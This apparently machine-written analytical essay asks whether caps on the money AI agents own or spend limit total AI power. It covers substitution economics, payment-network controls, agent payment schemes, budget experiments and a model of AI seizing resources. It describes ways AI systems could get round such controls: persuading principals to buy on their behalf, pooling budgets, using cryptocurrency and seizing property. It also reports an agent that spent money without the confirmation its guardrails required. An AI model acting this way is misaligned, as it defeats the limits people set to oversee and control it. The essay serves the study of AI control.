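# Whether Limits on Money Limit the Total Power of AI Systems

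## What a cap on money limits, and what makes a limit binding

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each one. Agents write software, book travel and have begun to pay for things. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have announced plans to build payments into agents' work, as Denton noted in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog.

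One proposal for keeping AI agents safe is to limit the money they can hold or spend. It assumes that a ceiling on the money AI systems may own, or may spend without approval, also puts a ceiling on their total power. Total power, or aggregate AI power, is the combined capacity of all AI systems, or of a group of them acting together, to bring about outcomes, whoever owns the means they use.

Much of this idea's appeal is that people can count money. A bank knows an account's balance to the cent and can refuse a payment above a set amount, which is one of Denton's reasons for thinking that payment systems could help govern AI agents. Nobody can read an AI system's motives in the same way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does not assume that observers could easily tell whether a given system is making plans. A regulator can cap money without knowing any of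 this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on who should answer for what AI agents do, similarly argues that whoever controls the resources an agent needs has leverage over it, whether or not the agent wants, fears or cares about anything.

Counting AI agents' money requires knowing which accounts they control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, cites the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's observation that no system yet exists for identifying and registering agents. Denton's list of possible rules begins with compulsory registration of the wallets that agents control and later includes caps on the value of those wallets.

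### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A limit on an AI system's money can apply to what the system owns, what it may spend without approval, or what humans spend to run it.

Current law already keeps AI ownership of assets close to zero. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) explains that the law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services, not as legal persons who can own or transfer assets. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), an AI system cannot get around this by founding a corporation, because existing rules require legal persons to oversee a corporation's management. *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains that, as a result, an agent cannot use ordinary financial services without a legal entity to sponsor it, and an agent that operates through a shell company or trust still depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

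An AI system can control money it does not own. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the exchange Coinbase announced a transaction between AI agents with access to cryptocurrency wallets, and that within months an agent holding a novelty token had reportedly become a millionaire. A rule about ownership alone would not have covered the agent's control of that wallet, whoever legally owned it. The same problem can arise in ordinary asset management. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* warns that the distinction between managing someone else's property and holding one's own can quickly disappear in practice.

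Some legal scholars would raise the ownership limit for the sake of safety. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run and that could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. This is partly to separate the assets an agent can use from the rest of its user's property, and partly to give courts something to confiscate when the agent does harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly suggests that an AI system with assets in its own name might respond to more stable incentives for good behaviour. If these arguments are right, an ownership limit of zero has a drawback, because a court cannot confiscate property from an agent that has none.

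A spending limit restricts the money an agent controls, whether or not the agent legally owns it. *How to Count AIs* describes an agent that runs a company and issues credentials to its copies. One copy may look into a service but may not pay for it without permission, while another may authorise purchases of up to $100. The bank checks the credential before it releases the money. A ceiling of $100 on each purchase does not limit an agent's total spending, because a thousand such purchases come to $100,000, so the limit must apply to cumulative spending. Whether several agents can pool their budgets is a separate question. A limit also has to be enforced. Denton describes a Washington Post journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm, although its guardrails required it to ask.

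Running costs are what humans pay for an AI system to operate, mainly for computing power (compute). *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of specifying company agents that includes a budget in tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and produces. In its example, an agent that reviews computer code may use at most 50,000 tokens. This limits how much the agent can think, even if it has no wallet.

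The three limits can be completely independent of each other. Suppose a company pays $5,000 a month for the compute of a purchasing agent and lets the agent spend $100 a month without asking. The agent owns nothing, so an ownership limit of zero would change nothing. A spending limit of $50 would halve the agent's budget without affecting its compute. A ceiling of $2,500 on running costs would cut the compute by about half and leave the budget at $100.

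A cap on money can also limit running costs when an AI system pays its own bills. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and so keeps operating after its owner has died. A spending cap below the price of the servers would shut it down. For most agents today, somebody else pays for compute. A financial limit, or money cap, is therefore a ceiling on what AI systems may own or may spend without approval, and a limit on running costs is a separate measure with different effects.

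### Power, and who holds it

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, whatever helps many different agents pursue many different goals in a given environment. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, adopts this definition and gives money as his first example, since an agent can use money for almost any goal. His other examples are technologies with many uses, such as computing and energy generation.

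On this definition, money is one kind of power among several. Carlsmith lists tasks that give significant power today to anyone who performs them at an advanced level: scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. *How to Count AIs* extends the idea of a resource to include rights, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery, permission to use a trademark, or access to an investment open only to certain investors. These rights let their holders do things that others cannot, and money cannot always buy them.

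Two senses of "power" matter for what a cap could achieve. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get someone to do what they would not otherwise have done. Carlsmith's definition concerns power-to, as Bales points out, and one party's gain in power-to need not be another's loss. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and more capable, and so do the patients who recover. Growth in aggregate AI power is therefore not harmful by definition. The worry is that AI systems could turn power-to into power over people, for instance by growing rich and employing them, or could use up resources that people need.

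The definition also implies nothing about whether AI systems will seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to arguments that AI agents will pursue power because it is useful. An agent has several goals at once, and it will not always sacrifice the others for one of them. The claim about money caps avoids this dispute because it concerns what AI systems could bring about if they tried. Someone can doubt that AI systems will ever seek power and still want a cap in case some do.

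Power that AI systems hold also differs from power that people gain by using them. Bales distinguishes AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, from a group of humans using AI systems to seize power over everybody else. The essay *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* predicts that people without money will lose much of their ability to wield power, and it warns that advanced AI may amplify present imbalances between people and then make them permanent. A cap on AI systems' money does not address that danger directly, because the people with money hold it in their own names.

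It can be hard to tell whether money adds to a person's power or to an AI system's. A fund manager might let an AI system choose her trades. As long as she understands the proposals and rejects some of them, the profits add to her power. If she comes to approve whatever the system proposes because she can no longer judge it, the system controls her money. Her fund then counts toward the total power of AI systems, even though she still owns all of it and the system has no money of its own.

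### When a limit binds

A speed limit of 200 km/h does not slow a car that can only reach 150. Economists call such a limit slack, and they call a limit binding if loosening it would change what someone can achieve. A limit's shadow price measures how much difference loosening it would make. For a money cap, that is the extra power AI systems could gain if the cap rose by one unit of money.

Cao and colleagues use the same idea to manage their token budget. Their agent chooses its behaviour θ so as to maximise its reward J(θ), while its token cost C(θ) must not exceed the budget B. The standard method for such a problem attaches a price λ to the budget and maximises

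J(θ) − λ·(C(θ) − B)

At the best choice of behaviour, λ is the value of one additional token. It is never negative, and it obeys a rule called complementary slackness:

λ·(C(θ) − B) = 0

One of the two factors must therefore be zero. If the agent finishes its task with tokens left, C(θ) is below B, so λ must be zero and a larger budget would not have helped. The controller that Cao and colleagues describe applies this condition while the agent works. Early in a task, when the budget is slack, it lets the agent reason at length and compare several approaches. As the tokens run down, the effective λ rises and the controller pushes the agent to be brief and act immediately.

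Their budget limits token use, but the same reasoning applies to a money cap if we replace reward with power and tokens with money spent. An agent with $100 to spend gains nothing from a larger allowance if its task is to summarise documents it can already open, so the shadow price of its cap is zero. If the task instead requires renting a server at $2 an hour, the allowance buys 50 hours, and each extra dollar buys another half hour of work. The cap then binds, and its shadow price equals whatever that half hour achieves.

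An agent can spend its whole allowance even when the allowance does not bind. Cao and colleagues infer a positive shadow price whenever the agent uses up the budget exactly, but complementary slackness also permits a price of zero in that case. The last dollar may have been just enough, or the agent may have wasted it. Finding out whether the cap binds requires changing it and seeing whether results change. The answer holds only for the conditions of the test, since an agent with new tools or permissions may find far better uses for the same dollar, or may no longer need it.

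### Why a binding limit may not be a ceiling

Even if a test of this kind shows that a money cap is binding, the cap may not keep AI power below any particular level, because AI systems may still become more powerful by means other than money. A limit is a ceiling on power if it keeps total power below some level however much those other means grow. Whether a money cap is a ceiling depends on how well the other means can substitute for money.

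A standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, makes the condition exact. Let P be aggregate AI power, m the money that AI systems own or may spend, and x all their other means taken together, such as permissions, influence over people and compute that somebody else pays for. Then

P = [a·m^r + (1−a)·x^r]^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to money. The number r, at most 1, sets how easily one kind of means can replace the other. Economists usually measure this ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). If money becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the other means, the ratio of other means to money in the best mix rises by 1/(1−r) per cent.

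When m stays at the cap and x grows without limit, the effect on P depends on r. If r is below zero, x^r approaches zero and P approaches a^(1/r)·m, a fixed multiple of the cap. If r is above zero, x^r and P both grow without limit. As r approaches zero, the formula becomes m^a·x^(1−a), which also has no upper limit, although it grows more slowly than x. A cap on money therefore puts a ceiling on power only if r is below zero, meaning that the elasticity of substitution is below one.

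To illustrate how much depends on this, suppose money and other means have equal weight (a = 0.5), the cap keeps m at 100, and x rises from 100 to 10,000. These figures are not estimates, and the values of a and r were not measured in AI systems.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | P when x = 100 | P when x = 1,000 | P when x = 10,000 | P as x grows without end | Shadow price of money when x = 10,000 |
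|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 100 | 182 | 198 | approaches 200 | 1.96 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 100 | 269 | 533 | approaches 1,600 | 4.05 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 100 | 316 | 1,000 | no limit | 5 |
| 1 | infinite | 100 | 550 | 5,050 | no limit | 0.5 |

All four cases start from the same point, with power at 100 and a shadow price of 0.5. A hundredfold increase in the other means not quite doubles power when r is −1, and multiplies it by about fifty when r is 1. The cap binds in every row because one more unit of money would increase power.

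The last column shows that a high shadow price is not a reliable sign that the cap is holding power down. The highest price in the table, 5, belongs to a case without any ceiling, in which power has grown tenfold under the cap. The price has also grown tenfold, because each unit of money is now combined with far more of everything else. If observers found AI agents straining harder every year against their spending limits, this would show that the limits bind, but it would be equally consistent with total power levelling off and with total power growing fast.

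Some ceilings are too high to be useful. When r is −0.25, the ceiling is sixteen times the starting level of power. When r is −0.1, which is an elasticity of about 0.91, it is more than a thousand times that level. Someone who relied on a cap for safety would need to know how hard money is to replace.

The formula makes four important simplifications. First, it expresses power as one number, but Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that without information about an agent's final goals, one cannot always rank its options by how much power they bring. A laboratory and a large social media following both give an agent power, and which gives more depends on what the agent wants to do. Second, the formula combines all other means into x, although money may be almost indispensable for some purposes and easy to replace for others. Third, it treats r as constant,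 although people and firms usually find more substitutes for a scarce input when they have longer to look. Fourth, it assumes that x grows independently of m. If AI systems have to buy some of their other means with their own money, a cap on m also slows the growth of x, and the cap is stronger than the table suggests.

### Three questions for each channel

AI systems might gain power without holding money through influence over the people they work for, persuasion of others, permissions they already have, and value that arises inside firms that use AI heavily. No measured value of r settles the matter for any of these channels, but evidence can help answer three simpler questions, whose answers together would provide much of the same information.

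*Can it grow without the AI handling money?* In the formula, the question is whether x can rise while m stays at the cap. The cap counts only the AI systems' own money. A company may pay a lot for the compute that runs an AI adviser, and the adviser's influence may grow with every month of service, but none of that spending would count toward the cap. A limit on running costs could still restrict that growth, which is one reason to distinguish the two kinds of limit.

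*Does tightening the cap reduce total power?* This question reverses the test for a binding limit. In the example with x at 10,000, halving the cap from 100 to 50 cuts power almost in half when r is −1, from 198 to about 100. As r approaches zero, the drop is from 1,000 to about 707. When r is 1, power falls only from 5,050 to 5,025, which would probably go unnoticed. This is the easiest of the three questions to test experimentally, because a researcher can give otherwise identical agents different budgets and compare what they achieve.

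*Can it be converted into money or into what money buys?* Conversion can undo a ceiling even where money is hard to replace. In the row of the table most favourable to a cap, r is −1 and power is 198. Suppose that AI systems persuade the people they work for to buy things on their behalf, and so convert 1 per cent of their other means, 100 units out of 10,000, into purchases one for one. These purchases serve the same purpose as money, but they go through the humans' accounts, so a cap on the AI systems' own money does not count them. Power rises to about 392, almost double. If the systems can convert half of their other means on the same terms, power rises to just under 5,050, the figure for perfect substitutes. As long as they can convert some constant share, power grows roughly in proportion to x, and no value of r restores the ceiling.

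## The case that AI systems need money to act at scale

The case for a money cap has three premises: acting at scale takes resources, money buys the other resources, and people can monitor and block payments. Acting at scale here means affecting many people or a large amount of wealth, rather than helping one person with one task. If all three premises hold, a bank or regulator could limit what AI systems do by limiting their money.

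In addition to these premises, a limit on total power requires that AI systems can get the resources only by paying for them, and that every payment must go through someone who can refuse it.

### Acting at scale takes resources

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein call their version of this premise the "resource constraint thesis". They define an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote particular goals. Almost any goal takes resources. An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock, for example, and every AI agent needs compute to run. An agent that plans ahead will therefore take account of whoever controls those resources.

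Compute is especially important to the argument because an AI agent stops without it and, with more of it, can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and use more memory. More food, by contrast, helps a person think only up to a point. Writers on AI safety usually treat the usefulness of resources as a reason to fear that AI systems will try to acquire them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful, arguing that the law can influence an agent that depends on resources.

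The thesis counts energy, compute, legal rights and permission to enter places or markets as resources, along with money, so it supports a limit on resources in general. Its examples include an agent that manages a warehouse, owns the goods in it and has a digital wallet for buying more. If a bank froze the wallet, the agent could keep shipping goods until the shelves were empty. If a cloud provider cut off its compute, it would stop at once. If another firm let it operate a second warehouse, its reach would grow even with the wallet frozen.

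An agent can need a resource without being short of it. A shop cannot open without electricity, but doubling its supply will not double its sales. The thesis shows that an agent with no resources can do nothing, but it does not show whether an agent that already has some money would do more if it had a larger amount.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use the thesis to support their proposal for AI-run companies that hold property. They expect that capable agents with bad goals will want resources regardless of the law, and that those that cannot get them lawfully will turn to less visible ones. If they are right, a very low cap could push AI systems towards resources that the cap does not count. A supporter of caps can answer that property gives an agent the capacity to do harm as well as a reason to behave, and that an agent might behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Arbel,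 Goldstein and Salib reply that courts could confiscate the assets, and that other AI-run companies would help to defend a legal order they profit from. Nobody has tested either prediction, because such companies do not yet exist.

### Money commands the other resources

Money is easier to exchange than other resources. An agent can use money to rent either a server or a warehouse, whereas it can't store goods in spare compute. A limit on money might therefore restrict an agent's access to many other resources at once.

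Another argument is that money will become more powerful as AI advances. At present it buys machines much more reliably than talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money to put into it, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Talent is scarce, buyers often cannot judge it in fields they do not know, and many of the best people care more about their work than their pay. AI systems that could do the same work would remove most of these obstacles. Anyone who could pay for the compute could run a copy of the best AI researcher, and the copy would not turn down dull work.

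If this is right, each dollar an AI agent may spend will achieve more, and the shadow price of a money cap will rise. Power can grow without limit even as the shadow price rises, as the table in the previous section showed.

The argument is also about people who must buy AI labour, but AI systems can supply their own. Suppose an agent needs software for which a contractor would charge $20,000. A cap of $100 rules out the contractor, but if the agent's human principal already pays for enough compute, the agent can write the software itself or divide the work among copies. AI progress therefore increases what AI systems can do without spending, as well as what people can buy. A cap would probably restrict AI systems longest when they need things that extra thinking cannot replace, such as land, energy, raw materials and services that the law reserves for humans. The conclusion also depends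 on the meaning of "capital", which in this argument includes data centres and factories that an AI system can operate for their owners without money of its own.

Another reason to think money is central is that people usually gain influence by earning and trading. Those who come to control a large share of a country's wealth usually do so by selling something and investing the proceeds, and rarely by force. A highly skilled AI system could legally do the same if it earned more than it cost to run. There is no obvious level of skill at which theft becomes more profitable than trade, since taking property by force requires planning, risks retaliation and can destroy the property. A cap on the wealth AI systems may accumulate would close this legal route to influence.

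A limit on money would limit the power of the AI systems that cause the least concern. A system content to earn its money by trading would comply or stop growing, while one prepared to steal would lose little. Closing the lawful route would also make unlawful ones more attractive. And people can gain influence without buying it. A minister's adviser or a popular preacher can sway more people than a millionaire can.

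### Limiting what money can buy

If money is dangerous because it can buy so many other things, a regulator could restrict what AI systems exchange it for rather than how much they have. The political philosopher Michael Walzer drew this distinction for human societies in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He uses "monopoly" for cases where one group holds most of a good, and "dominance" for cases where holding one good also brings command of many others. Walzer recommends "the reduction of dominance" as the main aim, ahead of breaking up monopolies, in a passage reproduced in a reader's blog post, *spheres of justice 3* (2019). A review in the Claremont Review of Books explains that, on this view, some people may justly be richer than others but should not be able to buy political office with their wealth.

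Walzer does this with blocked exchanges, which are sales that law or custom forbids. *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), from the same blog, summarises his list: selling human beings, votes, officials' decisions or criminal verdicts, and buying an exemption from military service or jury duty.

A cap might limit an AI agent to $100 and let it spend the money on anything. A blocked exchange might let the agent hold a million dollars but forbid it to buy compute, political advertising or the services of people acting in their own names. That ban would apply no matter how much the agent had saved or how many agents pooled their budgets.

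Blocked exchanges can also restrict conversions into money. Walzer objects both to buying political power and to using it to obtain other goods. A rule based on this view could therefore stop an agent from using its influence over an employer to have things bought for it. In the earlier worked example, AI systems almost doubled their power by converting 1 per cent of their other means into purchases, with no change to the cap.

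Arneson (2016), in *On complex equality*, reports Walzer's claim that trying to equalise people's money leads to state tyranny, and compares it with Robert Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Thousands of fans gladly pay a little extra to see Chamberlain play. He becomes rich, and a state committed to equal holdings would have to keep interfering with such choices. This objection is much weaker against a cap on AI agents' money, because a payment network can refuse an agent's transfer while its owner remains free to make the same purchase herself. But someone would still have to keep checking holdings, because trade keeps changing them.

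Blocked exchanges pose a different enforcement problem, because someone must classify each purchase. A cloud provider's bill for hosting a shop's website may look just like a bill for running more copies of the agent. An agent could also pay a person to buy the forbidden thing. Waldron (1995) raises a deeper objection in *Money and Complex Equality*, arguing that Walzer misunderstands money and is wrong to sort goods chiefly by whether people may exchange them for it. A safety rule can avoid that dispute over why some sales are wrong, because the reason to block an agent from buying compute is what the agent could do with it, whatever compute means to society.

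### Payments can be watched and blocked

In September 2025, Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, set out the case for using payment systems as a control point. He was writing on the Bank's staff blog, and his views are not necessarily those of the Bank.

Denton begins with compute, which many proposals for regulating AI already target. Regulators can detect large amounts of it, measure it and deny people access to it, and few companies supply the most advanced chips. But controls on the compute used for training do little to limit what a finished model can do once somebody connects it to tools. He counts access to money among the most important of these tools. An agent with money can hire people, buy compute to copy itself or advertise on social media.

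In Denton's view, financial activity has the same four properties that make compute a useful control point. It is quantifiable, because every payment has an amount. It is concentrated, because most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems. Those institutions can also detect transactions and exclude customers from making them. Denton takes these last two points from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who describe how the hubs of global networks can observe what passes through them and cut it off. Governments already use these hubs to fight money laundering and enforce sanctions. He argues that the controls do not need to stop every forbidden payment, as long as they make evasion difficult enough.

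Cutting off an agent's access to payments could therefore serve as a "kill switch". Denton proposes a two-tier system that would leave people's own finances alone and put AI agents behind a separate barrier. Regulators could relax the rules if the danger proved smaller than they feared.

Denton's boldest claim is that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale, at least in today's global economy. His examples show that money widens what an agent can do, but the claim also requires that nothing else can substitute for money. An agent that answers questions from a million of a bank's customers affects a great many people without buying anything, because the bank pays for the compute and already has the customers. Cutting that agent off from Visa would not reduce its reach. Elsewhere in the post, Denton is more careful and says the value of financial controls depends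 on whether access to money significantly increases what agents can do.

An AI agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency, since it can hold a wallet and trade under a pseudonym. Denton responds that most hiring and procurement still involves the regulated financial system, so the agent must usually exchange its cryptocurrency for ordinary money at some point, and regulators can watch the exchanges. He also expects decentralised networks to develop their own hubs, such as large exchanges and the companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to an ordinary currency). Still, he suggests that regulators may need new tools to deal with cryptocurrency.

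Denton's first answer is weaker when sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. If an agent pays a freelance programmer in tokens and she later converts them to pounds, the exchange sees a programmer withdrawing her earnings. It can trace the payment to a wallet but may not know that an AI system controls it. Similarly, when a person buys something on an AI system's advice, the bank sees only an ordinary customer. Denton himself expects the boundary between human and AI activity to blur.

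### The limits in agent-payment schemes

The payment schemes of late 2026 already include some of the controls that Denton had in mind, although companies designed them mainly to prevent fraud and mistaken purchases. In June 2026 Visa announced a partnership with OpenAI that would let users set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent may pay and require the agent to ask for approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Visa says it enforces these limits, so they would not depend only on the agent's compliance.

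The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a shared technical standard, uses signed digital records called mandates. A user who is present at the purchase approves the exact items and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs an "open" mandate, which sets a budget and states which cards or accounts the agent may use. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists other possible conditions for open mandates, including permitted payees, a range of amounts, a range of dates and rules for repeated purchases. A user could, for example, let an agent spend up to $200 on concert tickets from either of two sellers before the end of the month. Some of these conditions cap spending, and others are blocked exchanges in Walzer's sense.

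Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, checks that the buyer has authorised the agent and notifies both the merchant and the card issuer that an agent is involved. Mastercard also has an agreement with OpenAI, but Mastercard's management told investors that agents were not yet making a significant number of purchases, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reports that Visa was still bringing merchants and payment processors into a testing programme and expected more to join during 2027. There is therefore little experience of how these limits work when many agents are spending.

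In all these schemes the user chooses the limit, so a user who wants an agent to spend $50,000 can allow it. None of the published descriptions mentions a maximum for the combined spending of all agents. Setting one would require knowing which payments come from agents and which person or company each agent acts for. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard have begun work on a common "Know-Your-Agent" framework that would trace every agent to a verified operator, cardholder or company. According to Realtid's Swedish news report *Betaljättarnas drag*, the companies had not published a timetable or a technical specification.

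### Whether a larger budget brings more success

The previous section described a direct test of whether a cap binds, which is to give the same agent different budgets and compare what it achieves. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), at the software company Atlassian, came close to running this test in *EcoAgent-Bench*. They built 304 tasks from existing collections of questions and attached a price to each action an agent could take. The prices are in abstract units, not dollars: 18 for a local keyword search, 22 for reading a document, 70 for a broader web search, 260 for a "deep research" tool, and 520 for a call to a human expert.

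In 115 of the tasks, only the deep-research tool can reach the source that contains the answer. In 72, a cheap search finds the answer, so further spending is wasteful. Others test whether the agent pays for a stronger model only when the question requires one, or whether it gives up when a question rests on a false premise. An attempt succeeds only if the agent looks at the evidence, answers correctly and stays within its budget.

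Wu and colleagues ran three AI agents on the full set with these priced tools. The agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet succeeded on 24.0 per cent of tasks, compared with 17.4 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The Gemini agent spent the most on average, at 268 units, while the Sonnet agent spent 207 and the GPT-5.4 agent 97. Because the agents used different models, these results do not isolate the effect of money.

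Wu and colleagues varied the budget on two groups of tasks. They tested only GPT-5.4 on the deep research tasks, where solving a question takes about 322 units in total.

| Tasks | Measure | Tight budget | Medium budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 that need deep research | Budget | 202 | 370 | 644 |
| | GPT-5.4: attempts using deep research | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 72 that cheap search can solve | Budget | 90 | 240 | 480 |
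| | GPT-5.4: average spending | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| | Sonnet: average spending | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| | Gemini: average spending | 116 | 191 | 248 |

On the harder tasks, the medium budget was the first large enough to buy the tool needed to find the answer. GPT-5.4 bought that tool once in 115 attempts, and three times when the budget was almost twice as large. It used no tools in 64 to 79 per cent of attempts, depending on the budget. Wu and colleagues do not report its success rate at each budget, but it could not find the answers without the tool, so the extra money can have added very few successes apart from lucky guesses. On the easier tasks, all three agents already had the answer in front of them but still spent more as their budgets grew. Gemini used deep research in 1.4 per cent of these attempts at the two lower budgets and in 19.4 per cent at the highest.

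One example shows how an agent can fail with money left. GPT-5.4 had a budget of 480 units to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. It spent 228 units on local and web searches, then gave up with 252 left, 8 too few for the deep-research tool. A simple script that always bought deep research spent 322 units and correctly answered "Marvel". Wu and colleagues had given the script access to the correct answers, so its success shows only that the budget was large enough.

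The tight budget therefore barely constrained GPT-5.4, even though an agent that spent well would have gained a great deal from a larger one. How much an agent would gain from a slightly higher cap depends on how good it is at spending. Stronger models have followed the three that Wu and colleagues tested, and as agents learn when a purchase is worthwhile, a cap that doesn't limit them today may begin to do so. That is a reason to set caps early, but it also makes today's results a poor guide to what a cap will do later.

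In the experiment, an agent that exceeded its budget failed the task, but nothing stopped it from spending. Sonnet and Gemini both spent more on average than the tight budget allowed, which a real cap, such as a card network refusing payments, would have prevented. The tasks were also small, and no agent could earn, invest, hire a team or rent servers to run more copies of itself. These activities matter most to the claim about scale. A better test would let agents do them over weeks, with payments that fail at the limit, and would report what they achieved at each budget.

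### When property is not respected

All three premises assume that people hand over goods for money and that an AI system without money cannot simply take the goods. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018), an economics working paper that had not gone through peer review, examines a world where neither assumption holds. It adapts the "jungle" model of the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, in which the strong take what they want from the weak and nobody trades.

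Everyone in the model has a strength s between 0 and 1 and holds an amount f(s) of resources. Anyone can seize everything that weaker people hold, without losing anything or needing allies. Gans adds an AI system that owns nothing and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a harmless goal that a powerful machine might pursue to a harmful extreme. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, then in the only equilibrium it takes everything, even though it started with no property.

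Gans then lets the AI start weak and pay for strength. Reaching strength y costs c(y), so the AI chooses y to maximise

∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y)

An AI of strength y can seize the holdings of everyone weaker than it, which total the integral of f(s) from 0 to y. The AI keeps growing as long as the next person's holdings exceed the cost of becoming strong enough to take them. Suppose people's strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and everyone holds one unit, so that f(s) = 1. If reaching strength y costs c(y) = y²/4, the marginal cost is y/2, which never exceeds one half, so the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², the marginal cost is 2y, which reaches 1 at y = 1/2, so the AI stops after taking from the weaker half of the population.

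A money cap can still matter at the beginning of this process. The AI starts with nothing and has to pay for strength out of what it already holds. Gans notes that it can begin only if the first step is free, for instance because it can persuade someone to help. If the first step cost 10 units and a cap limited the AI to 5, it could not start. The cap has no effect once the AI is stronger than the people who enforce it.

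History gives some reason to think AI systems might seize resources instead of buying them. In most farming societies, conquest enriched rulers more than investment did, because nearly all wealth came from land. Industrialization changed this by making investment far more productive and war far more destructive. For an AI system that could quickly rebuild whatever a conflict destroyed, conquest might become profitable again.

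Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain weak and get what it needs through voluntary trade. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as its human makers, because a power-seeking AI would be stronger than it and would take its resources too. It would therefore choose not to create one. Gans suggests that this might make a ban on AI property self-enforcing, since AI systems could gain more from the protection of property rights than from evading them.

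Gans's result depends on his assumption that improvement creates a rival. He acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself while keeping its original goals would not have this reason to hold back, and that the danger would return. Copies with the same goals might not be rivals either. *How to Count AIs* describes an AI system that works out that its exact copies share its aims, and so trusts them with a company's assets. If such systems could gain strength together, a limit on their property would last only while someone stronger was willing to enforce it.

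## Whether limits on single agents add up to a limit on all of them

A bank that lets an AI agent spend $100 a day has limited that agent. If 10,000 agents have the same allowance, together they can spend $1 million a day without any of them breaking its limit. For N agents with a cap of k each, total spending can reach

M = N·k

The total therefore has a limit only if the number of agents has one, or if all the agents draw on one fixed sum.

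This weakens even the case most favourable to a money cap, where r is −1 in the earlier formula and total AI power cannot exceed twice the money that AI systems may spend. A cap on each agent fixes k but not M, so the ceiling on total power doubles whenever the number of agents doubles.

Pooling money does not change the total that agents can spend, but it raises the largest possible purchase. If each agent has $100 a day, 500 of them together have enough in a single day to buy a $50,000 machine that one agent's $100 could not buy. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether an agent's cap covers everything it pays out or only the allowance from its own user. If the cap covers everything, no agent could buy the machine alone, even with money from the others. The total must also exclude transfers between agents, because otherwise the same $100 counts twice, when one agent passes it to another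 and when the second agent spends it.

### One budget for many agents

In late 2025 an engineering team deployed a research system of four AI agents. Two of them got stuck in a loop, asking each other for clarification, and nobody noticed for eleven days. The team received a $47,000 bill for using the underlying model. This was a running cost, since the agents had bought nothing themselves. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses the case to argue that every agent should work under an explicit budget, which can cover tokens, web searches, computing time and money.

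Their scheme lets an agent divide its task among sub-agents and write a contract for each one. A conservation rule then applies to every resource R:

R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ ≤ R(parent)

The budgets that an agent hands out cannot add up to more than its own. Suppose an agent has $100, keeps $10 in reserve and gives three sub-agents $30 each. If one of them finishes after spending $12, the other $18 returns to the reserve, and the agent then has $28 to hand out. A sub-agent can also split its $30 among further agents. However many agents there are, together they can spend no more than $100, so an agent cannot increase its budget by making more copies.

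Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with one agent gathering material, another analysing it and a third writing the report. The budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it. The token count for a call to the model is available only when the call ends, so the system can refuse the next call but cannot interrupt the current one. Money is easier to control in this respect, because a bank can refuse a payment before it goes out.

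In another of their experiments, agents wrote code for 70 programming problems. Without limits, they used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem and solved 60.0 per cent. With limits, they used 3,461 and solved 52.9 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The token ceiling was 50,000, far more than the limited agents typically used, so most of the saving probably came from giving them running reports on their budget and half as many rounds of revision. Limits like these can prevent much waste while barely reducing what agents achieve.

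The conservation rule does not limit the combined budget of agents with different owners. Every family of agents has one parent at the top, and somebody chooses that parent's budget. If a million people each give an agent $100 a month, every family can obey the rule while their budgets total $100 million a month.

A limit on all agents would require an authority to act as their common parent. It could set one total budget for all AI agents in a country and divide it among their owners, much as governments issue a fixed number of pollution permits. If the budget were $1 million a day, 10,000 agents would get $100 each and 100,000 agents would get $10 each. Ye and Tan do not propose such an authority, and it would need a register of agents, which no country yet has.

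### How many agents there could be

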